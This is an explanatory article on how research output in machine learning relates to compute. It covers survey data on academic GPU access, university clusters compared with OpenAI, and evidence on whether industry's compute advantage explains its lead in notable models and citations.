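# Research productivity of compute-rich and compute-poor machine learning groups

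## Compute, research output and how they are compared

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers mostly run experiments in which they change a model or its training data, train the model, and measure whether it improved. Training takes computing power, called compute, and research groups have very unequal amounts of it. A doctoral student may share a few chips with the rest of a department, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

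Groups also differ in what they produce, and researchers disagree about how much of that difference comes from compute. This matters to universities, governments and companies deciding whether to spend money on chips or on people. Groups are usually compared by compute per researcher, which is a group's research compute divided by the number of people who do research with it. Groups with much more compute per researcher than others working on the same problems are compute-rich, and groups with much less are compute-poor. The terms are relative, so a university laboratory can be compute-rich compared with its neighbours but compute-poor compared with Google.

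### Why machine learning research uses compute

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers, until the model's predictions fit the data. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. One such operation on decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, carries out thousands of them at once. Engineers designed GPUs for video games, and researchers now train and run most models on them. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

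Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that links these units to money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a run attains. Denain and Wu put it at 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training a large model. They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 25 percent utilisation, one GPU-hour then yields about 9 × 10^17 FLOP. A run of 10^23 FLOP, the size above which Epoch AI calls a model large-scale, needs roughly 112,000 GPU-hours and costs about $225,000 at $2 an hour. Across the ranges for utilisation and price, the same run could cost from $120,000 to $560,000, so a dollar figure can be converted to FLOP only roughly.

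Most research compute goes to work other than single large runs. Researchers test their choices on a small scale because intuition is a poor guide to what will improve a model. For example, adding scientific papers to the training data can make small models worse, even though it sounds like an obvious gain. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) documents this testing for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models. The team ran more than 100 ablations, which are trial runs that change one thing and hold everything else fixed. The standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model for about a day and a half on eight H100 GPUs, or just under 300 GPU-hours. The final run used 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. Ablations and debugging, including an unplanned restart, took another 161,280 GPU-hours.

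In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can safely drop a change that hurts performance in small tests, but a change that helps still has to be tested in longer runs, closer in size to the final model. A group with only enough compute for small tests can therefore rule out bad ideas but cannot be sure that its promising ones will work at a larger scale.

Exploration takes a far larger share of compute at companies that develop their own methods than it did for SmolLM3. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the much smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, computer-generated training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of the arithmetic is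 probably smaller than their share of spending. Experiment compute, which is used to try out ideas, is the closest thing to a research input in the economic sense, but outsiders rarely see it separately from final runs and the cost of serving customers.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Only about one in six of the papers it examined stated how many GPUs were used, and when the team asked authors directly, many reported more than their papers did. Counting GPUs also treats old and new chips as equal, so Hao and colleagues measured arithmetic speed as well. When developers do not disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it, and grades its figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

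### Measures of output

Research output is even harder to count than compute. The simplest measure is the number of papers, which gives a landmark and a minor variation the same weight. This number is also getting easier to inflate. *More papers, fewer breakthroughs*, an analysis of the Scopus database of academic papers, found that publication volume rose sharply in almost every discipline as scientists took up AI tools, and it raises the worry that effortless publishing will crowd out risky long-term work. Paper counts also omit failed experiments. As Hao and colleagues point out, researchers seldom report these experiments, although progress depends on them, and failed experiments use compute like any others.

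Citations correct for some of this by weighting each paper by how much others use it. But they are distributed very unevenly. The foundation model papers that Hao and colleagues collected had a mean of 40 citations and a median of 8, because a few famous papers raise the average. A single paper can therefore decide a comparison between two small groups. Early publishers also collect a disproportionate number of citations, as Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) note in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. If two groups have the same idea and the one with more GPUs finishes its experiments a month sooner, its paper will be cited more, even though the groups differed only in speed.

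Awards, such as best-paper prizes at large conferences, are based on expert judgement of quality. They are too few for much statistical work, and prizes for lasting influence are typically given about ten years after the paper is published.

Many groups aim for a state-of-the-art result, which is the best score so far on a benchmark, a standard test that different teams run on their models. Scores are easy to compare, but they partly reflect how much compute a group used, which is an input to research rather than an output. A company can set a record without any new idea by training a model with a known method for longer on more chips. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for comparing models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, warns that leading models are reaching the top of the scale on existing benchmarks and that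 independent testing does not always confirm the results developers report.

The most common measure in arguments about compute is the number of notable models, which are those marked as important in Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models. Under Epoch AI's current criteria, a model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, advanced the state of the art, has over a million monthly users or has comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost exceeds both $1 million and 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date. The cost criterion makes the measure partly circular for comparing groups by compute, because heavy spending on compute can by itself make a model notable. When a developer releases several versions of a model, Epoch AI also prefers to list the one that used the most compute. Earlier criteria, in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*,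 set the citation threshold at 1,000 and did not include cost, so counts from different years may not be comparable.

Besiroglu and colleagues found a related problem in an older version of the data, in which models could qualify by being widely used. Companies reach large numbers of users far more easily than universities do, so the researchers dropped that criterion, which removed models such as Stable Diffusion that had qualified on use alone. Such adjustments still leave out research aimed at understanding. For example, Epoch AI says that a study of how performance grows with compute, carried out on small models that play board games, does not qualify.

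All of these measures depend on disclosure, and the companies with the most compute are disclosing less. Semafor reported that after the release of ChatGPT, top AI companies began asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. The Next Web's *New rules at Google DeepMind could slow down the pace of AI* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report, based on seven current and former scientists at the lab, that Google DeepMind had made publication harder to protect its lead. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the developers of several of the most resource-intensive models no longer reveal the training code, the size of the dataset or the length of training. When a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of general capability, stops publishing, its papers per GPU fall sharply even if its researchers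 discover as much as before, so the measure understates its productivity.

### Elasticity, average return and marginal return

Suppose that one measure of output has been chosen. The standard way to express how it varies with compute is an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a one percent change in compute. In its simplest form the relation is

Y = A·C^b

where Y is output, C is compute, b is the elasticity, and A stands for everything else that affects output, such as the number of researchers, their skill and their data. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies output by 10^b, as long as A stays the same. With b = 0.1 that is a factor of 1.26, or about 26 percent more output. With b = 0.3 output roughly doubles.

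| Elasticity b | Output after 10 times the compute | Output after 100 times the compute | Compute needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | 1.58 times | about 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | about 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 100 times | 2 times |

Small differences in b therefore matter a great deal. A large grant can double a group's output if b is 0.3, but no realistic grant would do so if b is 0.1.

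Comparing groups is hard because A, which covers everything besides compute that affects output, rarely stays the same from one group to the next. In an invented example, a company laboratory with 1,000 GPUs publishes 100 papers a year, and a university group with 10 GPUs publishes 20. The company has 100 times the compute and 5 times the output. Attributing the whole gap to compute would give an elasticity of about 0.35. But if the true elasticity is 0.1, the extra compute accounts for a factor of only 1.6, and the remaining factor of 3.2 comes from the difference in A, perhaps because the company has more people or better engineers.

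The same case shows why a high average output is a poor guide to the marginal return, which is the output one more unit of compute would add. Under the formula, the marginal return is b × Y ÷ C, the elasticity times the average output per unit of compute. With b = 0.1, another GPU would add 0.01 papers a year at the company and 0.2 at the university group, twenty times as many, although the company publishes five times as much. A funder who wanted the most additional papers would therefore give the GPU to the university group.

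That conclusion holds only if both groups could use the GPU equally well. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom academic groups often lack. In such a group, more engineering time may raise output more than any other input would, and extra GPUs may sit idle.

The formula also assumes that output rises smoothly with compute, which is not true of some projects. SmolLM3's final run would take almost four years on eight GPUs and two years on sixteen, and the model would be obsolete by the end of either run. Going from eight to sixteen GPUs therefore adds nothing to a group's output of such models, though it doubles the number of small ablations the group can run.

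### What is in dispute

There are three broad views on how compute affects research. The first is that compute decides who leads. Besiroglu and colleagues describe it as a key bottleneck for the best models and expect universities to play a smaller part in advancing them. The second is that talent and data matter more. Supporters can cite Hugging Face's judgement that, apart from iteration speed, careful selection of training data influences results far more than anything else. The third is that scarcity redirects research instead of stopping it. As Epoch AI puts the argument, labs short of compute have to look for efficient methods and try risky ideas that richer labs avoid.

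These views partly overlap. Iteration speed depends in part on compute, and Epoch AI says that testing whether an efficient method works at scale can also require a lot of compute.

One question is whether compute or people explain the lead of the compute-rich groups. The two are hard to separate because compute attracts talent. Eastwood, writing for MIT's Sloan School of Management, reports that companies' computing power and data make it easier for them to hire. If strong researchers tend to join compute-rich groups, a simple comparison will overstate the effect of compute, which is a form of selection bias.

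The return to compute may be steady or may have thresholds. If it is steady, every additional GPU helps a little, and spreading a national budget over many groups makes sense. If some kinds of research are impossible below a certain scale, spreading the same budget thinly could leave every group short of that scale.

People also disagree about which output to count, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Stanford HAI reports that China leads the world in AI publications and citations, while the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 to China's 35. Besiroglu and colleagues are concerned instead with universities' independent scrutiny of influential models, which none of the usual counts measures.

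## How much compute researchers have

Academic researchers often do not know how much compute their peers have. In two surveys, from 2021 and 2024, academics reported their own access to compute. Both are now dated, but they show how widely access varies and what a typical academic could do with the GPUs available.

### Surveys of researchers

For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), Lee, Puerto and colleagues sent a survey in July 2021 to members of the main scholarly society for natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text. They received 312 replies, of which 229 stated how many GPUs the respondent had or, if the respondent ran a group, how many each of its researchers had.

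About 62 percent of the people in the sample had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people (6.6 percent) had more than 100 each, and together they held 85.6 percent of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the sample. Those 15 people averaged about 640 GPUs each, while the other 214 averaged 7.5. The average for the whole sample, 49 GPUs, is therefore not typical of either group.

Researchers at large companies had more GPUs than academics did, but no pairwise difference between job sectors was statistically significant. Only about 77 respondents worked in industry, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Most of the inequality in GPU numbers came from a few extreme cases. Researchers at small companies had few GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, which suggests that scarcity depends on what researchers are trying to do as well as on how many GPUs they have.

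In the same survey, 57.4 percent said that in the previous year a lack of compute had stopped them from running an experiment important to one of their projects. About a third often or always felt that the field would have valued their work more if they had had more compute. This second finding reflects opinions about what would have happened, and researchers whose papers were recently rejected may be inclined to hold that view.

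Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. They recruited respondents in April 2024 through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60 percent were doctoral students. The questions were about the compute one person or project could use, not what a department owned. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days, while better-equipped ones could use four for weeks or eight to sixteen for days. Khandelwal and colleagues took one to eight GPUs as the usual range.

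The GPUs also differed widely. The RTX 3090, a desktop chip common in the survey, cost $1,300 and had 24 gigabytes of memory. The A100, built for data centres, cost $19,000, had 80 gigabytes and was more than four times as fast. Only 10 percent of respondents had access to the H100, then the newest generation.

Most respondents could not rent the compute they lacked, since 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Universities also have a reason to prefer buying, because a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But owning machines leads to queues. One respondent reported waits of two to three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. For 41 percent, the university's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of the models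 they can train. Sixty-six percent rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower.

Both samples were self-selected, and people who are short of GPUs may be more likely to answer questions about them. With 50 respondents, the 66 percent figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points from sampling alone. Some cases were far outside the usual range. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected universities there to share 10,000 H100s.

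### What a few GPUs can do

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train several published models from scratch on such hardware, using each model's original training recipe. For each combination of model and GPUs, they found the largest batch of data that fitted in memory, timed a few training steps, and multiplied the average time per step by the number of steps in the full run. This let them compare nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on four GPUs.

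Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, took three days to train on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s with default settings, the same run would take 41 days. Optimisation would cut this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

Khandelwal and colleagues achieved part of the saving through changes that had no drawback for the user. They compiled the model into code suited to the GPU, swapped in faster hand-written routines for some of its layers, and used fewer digits in some multiplications where the extra digits do not affect the result. They also tried techniques that save memory by doing extra work, such as discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, or splitting the model's data among the GPUs. Despite the extra work, these techniques often sped up training, because the freed memory left room for larger batches.

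Across the Pythia models, the best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the defaults. The best combination of memory-saving techniques was 2.3 times as fast as the median one. A group that doesn't test its settings can therefore lose half of its compute, so part of the apparent shortage of GPUs is due to a lack of engineering skill.

The optimised times, in days, for Pythia models of different sizes were as follows.

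| Parameters | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 4 H100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 31 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 69 | 32 |

An academic with four A100s could train the smallest of these models in a few days and the one-billion-parameter model in a few weeks. The largest would take almost six months on the same GPUs, or nearly five years on four RTX 3090s.

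These times are for a single run that never crashes. Comparing ten variants of Pythia-1B would occupy four A100s for 180 days. Khandelwal and colleagues show that academics can pre-train a modest model, which many had assumed they could not, but not that academics have enough compute to explore many ways of doing so.

Between 70 and 80 percent of respondents used their GPUs for work such as running existing models, training small ones, or fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular task. Only 17 percent pre-trained models, all with fewer than one billion parameters. Fine-tuning can take very little compute. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which adapting a language model using 400,000 sentences took about seven minutes on one GPU.

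### University clusters in 2026

Some universities have since bought far more compute. One of the largest academic clusters in the United States belongs to Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence and was founded with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) that the cluster has 1,144 GPUs, including 384 H100s and 424 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. An expansion announced in March 2026 more than doubled the cluster's size.

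Even there, standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. Sixteen H100s are a lot by 2024 standards. If doubling the number of GPUs again halved the training time, a user could train the largest model in the table in about 16 days. But the institute's co-director, Bernardo Sabatini, described demand for GPUs at Harvard as "essentially infinite".

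Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, open to the whole university, though the sum could change. At that price, each GPU would cost roughly $22,000, including its share of the other equipment. Sabatini estimated that the purchase would about double the university's AI computing capacity and said it would allow projects that use many GPUs for months, which Harvard has lacked.

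Harvard is not typical. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, examined the large shared computers of more than 50 leading American research institutions. They describe a few big purchases, such as Texas A&M University's $45 million system with 760 H100-generation GPUs, but estimate that university systems are growing only about 18 percent a year, against 43 percent for national laboratories and 78 percent for industry. If those rates held for five years, university capacity would grow 2.3-fold and industrial capacity 18-fold, so the ratio of industrial to university capacity would grow about eightfold.

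Those growth rates are only a rough guide to the compute available for machine learning. Many of the machines also serve physicists, chemists and engineers, and Shu and colleagues often compare them by their speed on LINPACK, a test that suits scientific simulation better than model training. They also left out installations that both had fewer than 100 GPUs and fell below a minimum speed, so a liberal arts college with a single desktop computer would not appear.

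### Compute per researcher at a university and a frontier lab

A rough comparison between Harvard's Kempner Institute and OpenAI shows the size of the gap. The two use different mixtures of chips, so comparing them requires a common unit. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

The Kempner Institute has 808 H100s and H200s, each counted here as one H100. If its other 336 GPUs are A100s, which are about a third as fast, the total is equivalent to roughly 910 H100s. If they match the H100, the total is 1,144. This estimate uses a middle figure of 1,000. The number of researchers sharing the cluster is an assumption. If every user held the maximum of 16 GPUs, 72 people would fill the cluster, so 72 is a sensible lower limit when it is busy. The calculation below uses 200 as a middle value and 400 as a high one.

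Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It based this on OpenAI's disclosure that its computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts. It divided that power by what each type of chip draws, assuming that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling when OpenAI added them (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). It also allowed for a small chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The close agreement is reassuring, although the second method also depends on assumed rental prices.

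Much of this compute serves customers. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI divides OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. The true split at the end of the year could differ, and a range of 40 to 60 percent for research and development seems reasonable. Anthropic appears to have devoted a larger share to research. Epoch AI cites $4.1 billion spent on training models in 2025, about 60 percent of Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion.

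The number of researchers is the least certain part of the estimate. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees in late November 2025, according to *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi on the news site The Information. By March 2026 it had about 4,500, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Both totals include people who don't do research, such as sales staff and product teams. The low estimate below divides the compute among 4,000 people, as if the whole company did research. The middle and high estimates assume 1,500 and 1,000 researchers.

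| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner cluster, in H100-equivalents | 910 | 1,000 | 1,144 |
| Researchers sharing it (assumed) | 400 | 200 | 72 |
| **Per researcher at the Kempner Institute** | **2.3** | **5** | **16** |
| OpenAI's compute, in H100-equivalents | 1.25 million | 1.74 million | 2.19 million |
| Share used for research and development | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Researchers (assumed) | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
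| **Per researcher at OpenAI** | **125** | **580** | **1,310** |

The middle estimates imply that a researcher at OpenAI had a little over 100 times as much compute as one at a very well-equipped university. The ratio ranges from about 8, if every assumption favours the university, to nearly 600, if every assumption favours OpenAI.

The difference in dates makes the gap look smaller, because the Kempner figure is from October 2026 and the OpenAI figure is from December 2025, before the Kempner expansion. If both were from December 2025, the middle ratio would be above 200. A typical academic in the 2024 survey had even less compute. Four A100s amount to little more than one H100-equivalent, and the researcher could use them for only days at a time.

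The comparison overstates how much compute an OpenAI researcher has for experiments, because the research total includes final training runs. Those runs accounted for slightly less than a tenth of the spending in 2024, and subtracting a tenth lowers the middle figure from 580 to about 520. OpenAI was probably the largest user of compute among the five frontier labs that Epoch AI tracks. The smallest, SpaceXAI, had an estimated 615,000 H100-equivalents in total, and its figure per researcher could be higher or lower than OpenAI's, depending on how many people share them.

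### Paying for access to models

A researcher's compute now also includes the use of models that run on someone else's chips. Companies sell access to their best models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. They charge by the token, a short fragment of text. Asking a question costs little, but coding agents, which write and run code over many steps, use far more tokens.

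OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of model output a day at API prices, and the 90th-percentile member more than $7,000. A chart from the same post, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that the median had been close to zero six months earlier. Over 250 working days, these rates come to more than $150,000 a year at the median and more than $1.75 million at the 90th percentile. By comparison, a university in 2024 could have bought a machine with four A100s for $85,000 and used it for several years.

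OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff in its research organisation as researchers, so the median covers more than scientists. OpenAI runs the models itself and does not pay API prices, but a university would, so they are the right measure of what it would cost a university to match this level of use. Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source project OpenClaw, had an API bill of $1.3 million for running 100 coding agents for a month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts that at about $13,000 per agent, or $3,000 with optimisation. The $13,000 figure is close to the API price of a month's use by OpenAI's median researcher.

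Token budgets constrain academics differently from GPU shortages. Anyone can buy a small number of tokens without joining a queue or hiring an engineer to maintain a cluster. But buying tokens leaves a group with no equipment to reuse, and the number needed to keep up is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about once a month. A grant that paid for enough tokens to keep up in spring could be far too small by autumn.

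Universities can avoid API charges by running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own GPUs, but this leaves fewer GPUs for training. Harvard appears to be preparing for both API and computing costs. According to The Harvard Crimson, the university's announcement of its new research fund listed access to leading AI models alongside servers and cloud computing.

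## The view that compute decides who leads

Advocates of the first view argue that advancing machine learning takes more compute than universities have, so companies lead. Besiroglu and colleagues make this case, as do Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, worked on both studies. Eastwood quotes Thompson's conclusion that the cost of research is pricing academics out.

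The argument starts with the growth of training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, while under Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, doubling takes about two years. At these rates, compute per model would grow 256-fold in four years while chips improved fourfold. If the price of a chip stayed the same, the cost of keeping up would rise 64-fold, and few university budgets grow that fast.

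Public money has not closed the gap. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson compare the $1.5 billion that American civilian agencies allocated to AI in 2021 with the more than $340 billion that companies worldwide spent that year. The difference in geographic scope alone cannot explain a 200-fold gap in spending. In Canada, academic demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform has grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

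A corporate lead in large models would matter less if universities still did the basic research and companies turned it into products. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that machine learning doesn't divide this way, because the same models serve both basic research and products. Researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. It was an advance in basic research, and companies used it in products almost immediately. If companies dominate the applied work, they also influence which basic questions researchers study.

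### Who trains the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 650 notable models and called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic teams produced about 65 percent of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have produced most of them since 2017, and their share reached about 81 percent in 2022.

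The gap is widest for models that learn from unlabelled data, such as language models and image generators. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest model of this kind from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1 percent of the compute of the largest company model. Chinese research organisations made a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry, which Besiroglu and colleagues link to generous state support. This suggests that universities and public institutes can train large models when they have funding for compute.

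The gap is smaller in less ambitious research. In papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field, teams with industry authors reported using hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30 percent of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, but some had no more than academics typically do.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked at the ten largest models of each year by parameter count. Industry's share of these models, as a three-year average, rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. They also tracked who held the best result on 20 benchmarks. Companies, alone or with universities, held it 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020. On sentiment analysis (judging the emotional tone of a text), academia led 77 percent of the time until 2017 and never led alone after 2020. These benchmark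 figures count joint work as industry's, so they overstate what companies achieved without universities.

More recent counts show the same pattern. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent. Five came from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other organisations and one from academia alone. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together produced 44 percent of the total.

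Epoch AI's way of classifying joint work affects these numbers. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* charts the same series. Its data run to November 2026 and are incomplete for that year. It explains that a model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30 percent of its authors come from academia and at least 30 percent from industry. A model with one academic author in four would therefore count as an industry model. Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois to three, so universities took part in more of this work than a count of one suggests.

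The model counts are not independent evidence, because any bias in which models Epoch AI's database includes would affect them all. Besiroglu and colleagues, Stanford HAI and Our World in Data all used versions of that database, and Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson took their list of large models from the study for which it was created. The counts also change between versions. Stanford HAI's full chapter lists 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, while its web summary lists 59 and 35.

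### Whether "notable" just means expensive

The obvious objection to the 91.6 percent figure is that Epoch AI's definition of a notable model includes a cost criterion that a typical academic group cannot meet. The minimum is $1 million, which at $2 per GPU-hour buys 500,000 GPU-hours, enough to run four GPUs for more than 14 years.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) covers an older set of 173 language and vision models, selected for citations, acceptance by researchers, state-of-the-art results and deployment in large projects, but not for cost. For 2022, the set includes 25 models from industry teams and two from academic teams, so industry's lead that year was about as large without the cost criterion. However, the deployment criterion favours companies, and state-of-the-art results often depend on compute, so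 some bias towards scale remains.

The 81 percent figure from Besiroglu and colleagues has a different limitation. They selected large-scale models by training compute, so the figure describes who uses the most compute and would be just as high if researchers had learned nothing from the extra compute.

### Papers and topics

Industry's share of papers is much smaller. The table combines Stanford HAI's figures with those of Hao and colleagues, who assigned each foundation model paper to the sector of its senior author.

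| Output | Period | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2025 | 92% | 1% |
| Foundation model papers at eight conferences | 2022–2024 | 22% | 74% |
| All AI publications | 2024 | 11% | 68% |

Universities write most papers even on foundation models, although Google and Microsoft have each published more of them than any single university. Advocates of the compute view can reply that most of this research starts from models that companies have already trained. Only about 13 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified concerned pre-training, and researchers most often used Meta's Llama models. Besiroglu and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which Google released its language model BERT in 2018 and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its variants then more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Academics can do a lot of research with such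 models, but companies decide which ones to train and release.

Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for signs that academics were leaving compute-intensive topics. They counted compute-related words in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10 percent rise in these words was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 percent.

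The word list is weaker evidence than the model counts. Besiroglu and colleagues drew the words from abstracts about models that used a lot of compute. The list includes "GPT", "Gshard" and "Megatron", all names of company models, so abstracts that mention them are more likely to come from companies. The overall pattern held under reasonable changes to the list. But even a real decline could partly reflect preference, since Besiroglu and colleagues note that academic research is more varied and often does not need much compute.

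Industry's share of conference papers rose for two decades and then fell. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 22 percent of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry author in 2000, and 38 percent did in 2020. In computer vision, *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) found a rise from under 20 percent in 2010 to over 40 percent in 2019. Nearly all of that growth came from joint papers, while papers by company researchers alone stayed between 2 and 6 percent.

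In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They found that the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably. Industry came to produce nearly all notable models during the same years as this decline, so it is more likely that companies now publish less of what they do than that they lost ground.

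### Who writes the most cited papers

*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an estimate that papers involving companies receive, on average, about twice as many citations as other papers. Liang and colleagues found that among papers published in 2015, those by industry-only teams were 74 percent more likely than those by academic-only teams to be in the top tenth by citations five years later.

Some of this advantage comes from who the authors are. Liang and colleagues modeled about 149,000 papers and found that accounting for team size, the authors' experience and citation records, subfield and publication year reduced the gap between industry and academic teams by about 30 percent. If they used natural logarithms, the remaining gap corresponds to roughly 20 percent more citations within three years. They had no measure of compute, so this gap could reflect better data, stronger engineering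 or a famous company's publicity as well as compute.

Joint papers by industry and academic researchers also complicate this view. Those with first and last authors from industry were the most likely to be highly cited, while those with academics in both positions were cited less and became even less cited over time. If access to a company's compute were the main advantage, academic-led teams with industry partners should have done better. But the data do not show whether the partners shared their compute.

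Industry-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, collected funding statements from about 49,800 papers at ten conferences. Of the industry-funded papers published from 2018 to 2022, 12 percent were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Companies may choose to fund researchers who would have been highly cited anyway, so this threefold difference does not measure the effect of the funding. Industry-funded papers also tend to cite one another, which raises their citation counts.

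Industry's share of the most cited AI papers, however, has fallen recently. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most cited AI publications of each year and attributes 19 from 2022 to industry, but only six from 2024. Academia contributed the most in every year from 2021 to 2024. The industry count excludes papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone appears on seven of the 2024 papers, so companies still take part in more of this work than the industry count shows. Papers from 2024 are still accumulating citations, so the ranking may change.

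Citations capture only one kind of contribution. Liang and colleagues also estimated each paper's novelty by how unusual the combinations of earlier work in its reference list were, which is a common proxy. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median industry paper, and academic teams kept their advantage after the same adjustments. The compute-poor sector therefore leads on this measure, although an unusual reference list does not guarantee a good idea.

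### Scrutiny and disclosure

Besiroglu and colleagues are more concerned about who will check the models than about prestige. They argue that companies have weak incentives to look for faults and publish them, because customers and regulators find AI risks hard to judge, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company, and careful testing can make a company lose its lead. Academics, especially those with tenure, can criticise a technology without risking their jobs. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2021 critique of large language models, after which one of its Google authors reportedly lost their job.

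They accept that companies can study some things better than universities can, such as how a model behaves inside a product with many users. They also recommend remedies that do not require universities to train large models. One is structured access, in which a company lets outside researchers test a model under controlled conditions, and another is independent auditing. These remedies make scrutiny less dependent on compute, because testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Outsiders doing this work may be limited more by whether they can get permission than by a shortage of GPUs.

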